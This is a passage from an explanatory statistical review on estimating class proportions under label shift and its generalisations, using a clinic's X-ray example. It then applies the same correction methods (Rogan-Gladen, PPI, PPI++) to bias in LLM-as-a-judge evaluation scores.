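| All hazy | 25.4% | 20.7% |
| All dense | 25.4% | 26.1% |

Hazy X-rays are weak evidence for or against disease, so extra ones barely change the MLLS estimate, while BBSE counts each one as a full flag. When the extra X-rays are dense, MLLS does slightly worse than BBSE.

Lecestre measures violations by the Hellinger distance. The squared distance between two distributions P and Q is half the sum of (√P(x) − √Q(x))² over all inputs x. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The proof starts from a robust method that compares candidate distributions using a bounded version of the likelihood ratio, so that no single patient can dominate the result. Lecestre shows that the ordinary maximum likelihood estimate also meets this method's definition of an estimate, so the method's guarantee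 applies to it too.

The theorem as stated collects its constants into one unspecified number, but they appear in the proof. If the classifier's probabilities are exactly right for the source, then with probability at least 1 − e^(−ξ)

‖estimate − q‖₁² ≤ (8/Δ²) × [302 H² + (4,200,000 k log(n/k) + 10,028 ξ)/n]

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute errors over the k classes and n is the number of target patients. H is the Hellinger distance between the actual target X-rays and the mixture that label shift would produce with the true proportions. For contamination, H² is at most λ₀. The number Δ measures how distinct the classes are. It is the smallest total variation distance between any mixture of some classes and any mixture of the remaining ones, which is 0.70 in the running example. Errors in the classifier's probabilities add a further term, which grows with the largest importance weight.

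With these constants, the bound is useless at realistic deviations. For 5% contamination and unlimited data, the bound on the error in the disease rate is about 785 percentage points, although the largest error in the table above is 6 points. If the true rate is 20% and the X-rays of diseased patients change as in the second explanation, H² is about 0.0016. MLLS is then off by about 6 points, and the bound is about 140 points. Even if label shift holds exactly, the clinic needs about 670 million target patients before the bound falls below 100 points.

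The theorem is more useful for showing how the error depends on its causes. The error disappears as the violation does, grows at most like the square root of the contaminated share, and can be larger when the classes look alike. Contamination makes little difference to the bound while λ₀ is small compared with k log(n/k)/n. That quantity is about 1.2% for 1,000 target patients but only 0.02% for 100,000, so violations matter more as sampling error shrinks, as they did in the simulation of the 2026 confidence regions.

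Lecestre takes the theorem as support for an observation by Saerens and colleagues that maximum likelihood seemed more robust than the confusion-matrix method. But the theorem gives no bound for BBSE, and the table of contaminated estimates contains an example favouring each method. The clinic also cannot calculate H from unlabelled data, because H depends on the true proportions. In the earlier table of two explanations, a mixture with 20% diseased fits the counts perfectly even if the true rate is 28%.

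### When a known feature explains the change

Sometimes the features of a class change only because the mix of its members has changed. Suppose the classifier detects 90% of diseased older patients and 60% of diseased younger ones, with a false alarm rate of 10% in both groups. Two thirds of the diseased patients in the source are older, which gives the usual detection rate of 80%. A new wave then infects only younger people. The detection rate falls to 60%, and BBSE estimates a disease rate of 14% when the true rate is 20%.

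However, nothing has changed within either age group. If the groups are equally large, the classifier flags 30% of younger patients and 10% of older ones. Estimating the rate separately for each group gives (0.30 − 0.10)/(0.60 − 0.10) = 40% for the younger group and 0% for the older one, so the overall rate is 20%.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022) called the underlying assumption sparse joint shift. Write z for a few features such as age, and x for all the others. The assumption is

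q(x|y, z) = p(x|y, z)

while the joint distribution of y and z may change in any way. With no features in z, this is ordinary label shift. If the clinic knows which features belong in z and they take only a few values, it has a separate label shift problem for each value. It can then identify the disease rate in each group, provided that diseased and healthy patients look different within the group and that the source contains both.

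Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2025), in *A generalized approach to label shift*, concentrate on the part of sparse joint shift that affects diagnosis. If only the age mix changes, the probability of disease given a patient's age and X-ray stays the same, and no correction is necessary. They therefore study conditional probability shift, in which p(y|z) changes, and prove a version of the Bayes correction:

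q(y|x, z) is proportional to p(y|x, z) × q(y|z)/p(y|z)

In their example, the disease rate rises from 40% to 50% among older people and falls from 20% to 10% among younger ones. The two groups are the same size, so the overall rate stays at 30%. A correction based on the overall rate therefore changes nothing, even though both groups need one.

Separate estimates become noisy when z has many values. With 50 target patients in a group, the standard error in the running example is about 9 points. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk instead describe q(y|z) with a logistic regression and fit it by an EM procedure like the one for MLLS. Each round corrects the patients' disease probabilities with the current regression, then refits the regression to the corrected probabilities. The likelihood never decreases, but Teisseyre and Mielniczuk don't prove that the procedure finds the best fit.

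They tested this method, CPSM, on MIMIC, a database of intensive-care patients. They resampled the source so that a disease was equally common among patients under and over 60, then raised its rate among older patients in the target. The table gives results for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease with logistic regression as the classifier. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the diseased patients classified correctly and the healthy patients classified correctly, so guessing gives 50%. SEES, Chen and colleagues' method for sparse joint shift, reweights the source to match the target features.

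| Source rate | Rise among older patients | No correction | BBSE, retrained | MLLS | SEES | CPSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 points | 51.0% | 57.8% | 56.7% | 51.7% | 60.8% |
| 10% | 70 points | 52.4% | 62.3% | 63.5% | 77.4% | 84.2% |
| 20% | 70 points | 58.2% | 63.4% | 64.1% | 85.5% | 84.5% |

Allowing the rate to depend on age helped a lot when the rise was large. The choice between CPSM and SEES is less clear. SEES usually had slightly better balanced accuracy with a neural network classifier, but CPSM was faster, taking about 90 seconds with logistic regression compared with 430 for SEES. MLLS took a fraction of a second.

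A rise of 70 points is extreme, and the resampling ensured that the assumption held with age as the relevant feature, z. A real clinic would have to choose which feature to use. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk leave open how to choose z from data, how to test whether p(y|z) has changed, and how well the method tolerates small violations. If a new X-ray machine caused the change, no patient characteristic would explain it.

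### The same change in every class

A new machine affects everyone's X-rays. Lang and Liu (2025), in *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift*, allow any feature to change as long as the relative change is the same in every class:

q(x|y)/p(x|y) = h(x) for every class y

They were motivated by COVID-19, which changed the symptoms even of patients with a known disease. Under their assumption, called general conditional shift, if hazy X-rays become twice as common among diseased patients, they must also become twice as common among healthy ones. The frequencies within each class must still add up to 1, so in the running example clear X-rays must become 9% rarer and dense ones 15% rarer in both groups. The classifier then flags 82% of diseased patients and 18% of healthy ones. At a true disease rate of 20%, BBSE estimates 29%, but MLLS still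 estimates 20%.

MLLS succeeds because h(x) cancels out. An X-ray that was 34 times as common among diseased patients as among healthy ones still is, so the Bayes correction doesn't change. The class proportions follow from the requirement that h(x)p(x|y) add up to 1 within each class. Since h(x) is the target frequency q(x) divided by Σ q(y′)p(x|y′), this requirement is

Σ q(x) p(x|y) / Σ q(y′) p(x|y′) = 1 for every class y

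where the outer sum runs over inputs and the inner one over classes. When all proportions are positive, this is exactly the condition for the likelihood in MLLS to be at its maximum. Under the linear independence that MLLS already requires, the likelihood has only one maximum, so the proportions are identifiable, as Lang and Liu prove.

The same equation implies that if the likelihood peaks where all proportions are positive, some h(x) makes general conditional shift fit the target X-rays perfectly, whatever they look like. The clinic therefore has almost no way to discover from unlabelled data that the assumption is false. Adopting the assumption in effect means trusting the MLLS estimate.

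The assumption is also more restrictive than it appears. Suppose the new machine blurs one X-ray in ten, regardless of what it shows, so that it looks hazy. Hazy X-rays become 2.15 times as common among healthy patients but only 1.73 times as common among diseased ones, so the assumption fails. MLLS still estimates 21.5%, while BBSE estimates 31%. Maximum likelihood can therefore be a good choice for this kind of damage even when the assumption is only roughly true.

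Lang and Liu obtain the source probabilities from a deep network, estimate the proportions by maximum likelihood and apply the usual Bayes correction. They prove that the resulting classifier approaches the best possible one at a nearly optimal rate. Their simulations used four features, 100 to 600 source examples and 400 target examples, and included a shift that satisfies general conditional shift but not label shift. Under that shift, their classifier made fewer errors than all four competitors, two of which used target labels. But one competitor maximised the same likelihood with probabilities from a nearest-neighbour method, so the advantage over that method must come from better probabilities rather than the weaker assumption.

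They also examined records of 2,149 patients assessed for Alzheimer's disease, with non-smokers as the source and smokers as the target. A statistical test gave evidence against label shift (p = 0.02). They then estimated q(x|y)/p(x|y) separately for patients with and without the disease and found the two ratios were mostly close. Both checks used the smokers' diagnoses, which a clinic facing this problem wouldn't have.

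### Label shift combined with covariate shift

Factorizable joint shift is broader still. It requires only that the change in the joint distribution splits into a factor for the input and a factor for the class:

q(x, y)/p(x, y) = a(x) b(y)

Setting a(x) to 1 gives label shift, and setting b(y) to 1 gives covariate shift. *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited* (Tasche, 2026) shows that every factorizable joint shift is equivalent to a label shift followed by a covariate shift, extending an earlier result to numerical outcomes. In a clinic, for example, the disease might first become rarer, and doctors might then start sending different kinds of patients for X-rays. Generalised label shift also leads to factorizable joint shift if the network's features keep all the information about the class.

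The Bayes correction now uses b(y) in place of the importance weight. Unlabelled data don't determine b(y), because for any choice of b, we can choose the factor a(x) to account for whatever mismatch remains in the X-rays. In the running example, three choices of b fit the same 1,000 X-rays perfectly but give different disease rates. Setting b to 0.4 for disease and 1.6 for health gives 20%, equal values give 34%, as under covariate shift, and 2 for disease and 1 for health gives 45%.

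Tasche therefore adds the constraint that a(x) average 1 within each source class. Then b(y) is the importance weight, and the assumption is mathematically the same as general conditional shift. The constraint makes the problem solvable, but there is no obvious reason why doctors' decisions about whom to X-ray would satisfy it. A clinic can assume either label shift or the constrained version without affecting diagnosis, because the same class proportions give the same corrected probabilities. The choice does affect estimates of what the X-rays of diseased patients now look like.

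Information from outside the X-rays can replace the constraint. Tasche showed in earlier work that, with two classes, b has exactly one solution, up to a common factor, if the clinic knows the overall disease rate in the target. A public-health survey of the same population could supply the rate, even if nobody links its results to individual X-rays.

When the outcome is numerical, its target distribution may not be determined even if label shift holds. In Tasche's example, the outcome can be any real number but the input takes only two values. An EM procedure started from three different guesses reproduced the target inputs almost perfectly each time, yet ended with three clearly different distributions of the outcome.

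### Several sources, some of them corrupted

A clinic with data from other hospitals can compare them. Xu, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Source Domain Adaptation under Label Shift*, assume m labelled sources, of which at most a share ε violate label shift:

q(x|y) = pⱼ(x|y) for every class y and every uncorrupted source j

The bad sources can differ from the target in any way, and nobody needs to know in advance which sources are bad. Suppose the classifier flags 10% of healthy patients at all five source hospitals, but detects 80% of diseased patients at four of them and 60% at the fifth. If it flags 24% of target patients, the first four confusion matrices imply a disease rate of 20% and the fifth implies 28%. Discarding the outlier leaves an estimate of 20%.

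The method of Xu and colleagues applies this idea to the inputs. For a proposed set of class proportions, it measures how badly each source's reweighted examples match the target, then subtracts the mismatch at a rough initial estimate. It drops the chosen share of sources so that the remaining differences vary as little as possible, adjusts the proportions to improve the average match, and repeats. For good sources, the subtraction removes much of the noise common to both mismatches, so the bad sources stand out more. The procedure may stop at a local optimum, and the user must supply an upper limit on ε.

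In theory, the effect of the bad sources on the error is roughly √(ε/n), where ε is the fraction of sources that are bad and n is the number of examples per source. Increasing n from 100 to 10,000 would therefore reduce this effect by a factor of ten. But the effect of contamination in the target remains however many patients the clinic sees. Xu and colleagues report that their method performed better than existing methods in simulations and on real data.

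The guarantee depends on the target resembling the majority. If the clinic itself has installed the new machine, the estimates from all the other hospitals may agree and still be wrong for the clinic's patients. In the example with five hospitals, the true disease rate would be 28% if the clinic's patients resembled those of the hospital that the method discards.

### Tests without labels and a small labelled sample

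With a single source, the more kinds of change an assumption allows, the harder it is to refute using unlabelled data. The table assumes that the source contains every kind of input found in the target.

| Assumption | What unlabelled target data determine | When they can contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Label shift | Class proportions | When no mixture of the source classes fits |
| Sparse joint shift or conditional probability shift, with known z | Class proportions for each value of z | When no mixture fits for some value of z |
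| General conditional shift | Class proportions | Only when the likelihood peaks with some class at zero |
| Factorizable joint shift | No class proportions | Never |
| Corrupted sources | Class proportions, if the target resembles the good sources | When too few sources fit the target with the same proportions |

Labelling a few target patients can distinguish explanations that fit the X-rays equally well, but the choice of patients matters. In the running example, 67% of flagged patients are diseased under the 20% explanation and 70% under the 28% one, so labelling them helps little. Among unflagged patients, the shares are 5% and 15%, so an expert would need to label only about 60 of them to distinguish the explanations with 80% power at the 5% significance level, compared with about 210 patients chosen at random.

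Labels can also replace the assumption. If an expert labels 100 random flagged patients and 100 random unflagged ones, the clinic can estimate the disease rate as

0.24 × diseased share of flagged patients + 0.76 × diseased share of unflagged patients

This estimate is correct on average no matter how the X-rays have changed, as long as the expert's labels are right. Its standard error is about 2 percentage points if the true rate is 20%, compared with 2.8 points for 200 patients chosen without regard to the flags. BBSE reaches about the same precision with 1,000 unlabelled patients, but only if the classifier's flag rates within each class haven't changed.

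## Correcting the scores of language-model judges

Because human graders are slow and expensive, developers of language models often use another language model to grade their model's answers, and report the share that this judge marks as correct. This figure is a biased estimate of the true share of correct answers, just as the clinic's flag rate is a biased estimate of its disease rate, and the same algebra corrects both.

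### The Rogan–Gladen formula

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the example of a judge that wrongly passes 30% of incorrect answers and wrongly fails 10% of correct ones. If a share θ of the answers is correct, then

pass rate = 0.90θ + 0.30(1 − θ) = 0.30 + 0.60θ

The pass rate equals the true accuracy only at 75%, where the two kinds of mistake cancel out. A model that is right 20% of the time has a pass rate of 42%, and one that is right 95% of the time has a pass rate of 87%. Pass rates also understate differences in accuracy between models. If a model improves from 50% to 60% correct, its pass rate rises only from 60% to 66%.

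Solving for θ gives the clinic's shortcut for two classes, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

θ = (pass rate − false-pass rate) / (true-pass rate − false-pass rate)

A judge's true-pass rate is the share of correct answers that it passes, and its false-pass rate is the share of incorrect answers that it passes. If these rates are 90% and 30%, an overall pass rate of 60% means that (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 50% of the answers are correct.

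This is the confusion-matrix estimator for two classes, with "correct" in place of "diseased" and "passed" in place of "flagged". The two equations are

0.90θ + 0.30(1 − θ) = 0.60

0.10θ + 0.70(1 − θ) = 0.40

BBSE reaches the same answer using importance weights. The identity also holds for more than two grades. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that gave 1,000 conference papers one of six grades and tended to avoid the extremes. It graded 312 papers "weak accept" when the true count was 250, and the correction reduced the count to 265. But for "weak reject", the correction turned an overcount of 22 into an undercount of 20. The correction depends on a six-by-six table of rates, which is hard to estimate from 200 labelled papers.

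### How precise the corrected score is

Evaluators estimate the judge's error rates from a calibration set, which contains answers that both humans and the judge have graded. Let p be the pass rate on n new answers, and let s and f be the true-pass and false-pass rates, measured on m₁ correct and m₀ incorrect calibration answers. The variance of the corrected score is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + θ² s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀] / (s − f)²

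Lee and colleagues build a confidence interval on this formula, with slight adjustments that improve it for small samples. With 1,000 new answers and 100 calibration answers of each kind, the 95% interval in the example runs from about 39% to 60%. An evaluator who treated the pass rate as the accuracy would report 57% to 63%, a much narrower interval that excludes the true value of 50%.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the calibration set. Running the judge on an unlimited number of new answers would reduce the standard error only from 5.2 to 4.6 percentage points. Choosing the calibration answers well can help more. If the judge passes only 36% of answers, about 10% of all answers are correct, so the false-pass rate matters most. Under the rule proposed by Lee and colleagues, about 150 of the 200 calibration answers would then be incorrect.

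In their simulations, the interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time at every accuracy from 0% to 100%. They also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs, and they used a random 10% of the human votes for calibration. The correction brought the average bias in six models' win rates close to zero. The intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. Because the split was random, the judge had the same error rates on the calibration pairs as on the rest, apart from chance, so the experiment did not test the correction when those rates differ.

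An evaluator with 200 human labels could also ignore the judge and have people grade 200 of the new answers. In the example, this gives a standard error of 3.5 points, which is lower than that of the corrected score even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. Lee and colleagues work out when using the judge is better than human grading alone. A judge that is equally reliable on correct and incorrect answers must be right at least 85% of the time to help at all, and at 85% it helps only when about half the answers are correct. A judge that is right 90% of the time helps when between 17% and 83% of the answers are correct.

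None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was good enough. Assessing expert material is still difficult for recent models. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of scientific papers. They then built a benchmark that applies the scientists' criteria automatically to measure how well AI systems review papers. GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 reached F1 scores of only 41% to 51%, where F1 combines the share of relevant items that a system finds with the share of its items that are relevant.

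### One calibration set for several models

The Rogan–Gladen formula allows the share of correct answers to change, but the judge's two error rates must be the same on the calibration set and on the answers being scored. Lee and colleagues consider this realistic because evaluators usually keep the same judge and prompt. They acknowledge that the length or style of the answers could still change the error rates.

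Suppose the calibration answers came from an older model that is right half the time. A new model is equally accurate but writes longer and more confident answers, and the judge passes 45% of its incorrect answers instead of 30%. The new model's pass rate is 67.5%, and the formula gives (0.675 − 0.30)/0.60 = 62.5%. The raw pass rates show a false improvement of 7.5 points, which the correction increases to 12.5. With a shared calibration set, the corrected difference between two models is the difference in their pass rates divided by 0.60. This division restores real differences that the judge has shrunk, but it also magnifies false ones.

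Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found errors of this kind when comparing Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions with known answers. The judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether that reasoning led to the correct answer. Fiedler used a random third of the questions for calibration. In the shared version, all calibration labels came from Qwen's answers. The table gives Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

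| Subject and judge | True lead | Raw pass rates | Corrected, shared calibration | Corrected, separate calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| Math, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 (−7.0 to −0.7) | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) | −0.8 (−8.6 to +7.2) |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
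| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |

In biology, Gemma was more accurate than Qwen, but the shared correction estimated that it was far less accurate, with an interval that excluded the true value. The judge, Mistral Large, marked 99% of Qwen's correct answers as correct but only 75% of Gemma's. With those rates, the error formula for changed class features predicts that Gemma's corrected accuracy will be about 46 points too low. The corrected estimate was 24%, and the true accuracy was 77%. Calibrating the judge separately for each model removed the false confidence but gave intervals too wide to be useful.

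Fiedler recommends reporting J, the true-pass rate minus the false-pass rate, for each model. J is the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula, so a small J magnifies every error. A difference in J between models suggests they should not share a calibration set. In biology, Mistral Large's J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. In math, the shared correction gave wrong results with high confidence even though the intervals for the difference in J included zero. Comparing J also requires human labels for every model, so sharing saves less labeling.

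The difference between two models' raw scores can be nearly right by luck, even when both scores are far too high. On law questions, Mistral Large marked 72% of Gemma's answers and 70% of Qwen's as correct, although only 33% and 31% were. The two errors were almost equal, so the raw difference of 2.5 points was very close to the true difference of 2.6.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) does not use the judge's error rates at all. It measures how far the judge's average verdict is from the truth on a labelled sample and subtracts the difference:

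estimate = pass rate on new answers + (share correct − pass rate) on labelled answers

If the judge passes 60% of the labelled answers but only 50% are correct, PPI lowers every pass rate by 10 points. The method works whatever mistakes the judge makes, as long as the labelled answers are a random sample of the answers being scored.

A refinement called PPI++ decides how much to rely on the judge:

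estimate = share correct among labelled answers + λ × (pass rate on new answers − pass rate on labelled answers)

PPI++ does not use the judge's scores when the weight λ is 0, and it is ordinary PPI when λ is 1. It chooses λ to minimise the variance, so a useless judge gets a weight near zero. The Rogan–Gladen formula lacks this protection because it divides by a number close to zero when the judge is poor.

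Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive an estimator with the smallest possible variance in large samples, also assuming that the labelled answers are a random sample. It calculates the share of correct answers for each verdict. In the example, 75% of the passed answers and 12.5% of the failed ones are correct, so the estimate is 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.125 = 50%. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that for yes-or-no verdicts, PPI++ with the best λ and a maximum likelihood fit are both as precise as this estimator. For ratings on a scale, their estimator can be more precise than PPI++, because the relation between rating and quality need not be a straight line. They also prove that the Rogan–Gladen estimate has a larger variance than ordinary PPI unless the judge is perfect.

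The methods rank differently when the labelled answers are not representative. The table assumes the judge from the example, 200 labelled answers, and 1,000 new answers, half of which are correct. In the last column, the labelled answers come from an older model that is right 75% of the time, and the judge's error rates are the same for both models.

| Method | Standard error, random labelled sample | Average estimate, labels from the older model |
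|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 3.5 points | 75% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 5.2 points | 50% |
| PPI | 3.4 points | 60% |
| PPI++ or efficient estimator | 2.9 points | 67.5% |

With a random sample, PPI++ and the efficient estimator have the smallest error, and the Rogan–Gladen formula has a larger error than human labels alone. With labels from the older model, only Rogan–Gladen is right on average. Simulations by Lee and colleagues gave the same pattern. In the example, Rogan–Gladen is the more accurate choice when the share of correct answers differs between the two sets by more than about 7 points. Chen and colleagues identify this situation as label shift, which can occur, for example, when a developer introduces a model in a new region, and they leave it to future work.

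They also compared the estimators on Chatbot Arena votes for Claude Opus 4 against three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and 10% of the votes as labels. The 90% intervals from PPI++ and the efficient estimator were 27 to 30 points wide and contained the true win rate about 90% of the time. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, so they gave almost no information. But the standard formula applied to the 40 to 50 human votes alone gives narrower intervals than any of these, 23 to 26 points wide, so the judges seem to have added little here.

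In Fiedler's comparison, PPI++ came within about 1 point of the true difference in math when each model had its own labels and the total number of labels stayed the same. In biology it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 or 15 points instead of 4.8. When the models share one calibration set, PPI++ is no safer than Rogan–Gladen. Fiedler proves that λ must then equal 1/J for the estimate to be right on average, which turns PPI++ into the Rogan–Gladen formula.

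### Bounds on the judge's error rates

When human labels are scarce, a judge's measured error rates can be far from its true ones. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) fit the model's failure rate and the judge's two error rates together by maximum likelihood. They restrict each error rate to a range so that the fit can't explain the judge's verdicts with implausible values. By default, the range is a 75% credible interval calculated from the labelled answers. If the judge passed 3 of 10 incorrect answers, the fitted false-pass rate must lie between about 18% and 49%. If it passed 30 of 100, the range narrows to about 25% to 36%.

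Their theory covers the simpler case in which the evaluator fixes both error rates in advance. In the example with 1,000 new and 200 labelled answers, fixing them at their true values would reduce the standard error from 2.9 to 2.1 points. A wrong value causes a bias that more data cannot remove. But if the true-pass rate is right, fixing the false-pass rate is still better than estimating it when the chosen value is within about 4 points of the truth. With ten times as much data, that margin shrinks to about 1 point.

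Shen and colleagues tested the version with ranges on toxic comments and on unsafe answers from a language model. Its mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of PPI++ and similar methods, which makes the typical error up to about 5% smaller. Grouping the answers by the judge's confidence and applying the method within each group lowered the mean squared error by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were few. No theory guarantees these gains, because the method uses the same labels to set the ranges and to do the fit.

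The method assumes that the labelled answers come from the same distribution as the unlabelled ones, so it doesn't help when a new model changes the judge's error rates. Bounds from outside knowledge could help in that case, as they could for the clinic. Suppose an evaluator has no labels for the new model but is confident that the judge passes 85% to 95% of its correct answers and 25% to 45% of its incorrect ones. A pass rate of 67.5% then implies an accuracy between 45% and 71%, not counting sampling error.

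### A quality gate that never fails

No correction is possible if the verdicts carry no information about quality. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders in multi-turn conversations. An automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them, such as mishandled order confirmations.

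The language-model judge had flagged many such problems, with notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. However, the gate did not use the judge's scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. The scoring scheme also had no category for errors in the order itself, so 113 of the 114 notes about confirmations or cart contents ended up under "brand voice".

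For these defects, the gate's chance of flagging a conversation was zero, whether the conversation was defective or sound. The Rogan–Gladen formula then divides zero by zero, so any defect rate fits the data. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the formula cannot recover the true rate from such a gate. When a gate reports some defects, they estimate from its measured detection rate that the true number is three to six times the reported number.

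Reusing that multiplier would be risky because the judge was better at catching problems visible in a single reply, such as an answer in the wrong language, than errors that depended on earlier turns. If developers fixed the single-reply problems, the remaining defects would be harder to catch and the detection rate would fall, even with the same judge and prompt. An evaluator could use the judge's notes instead of the gate's verdicts, but would first need people to label individual conversations as defective or sound to measure how often the judge writes a note about each kind.
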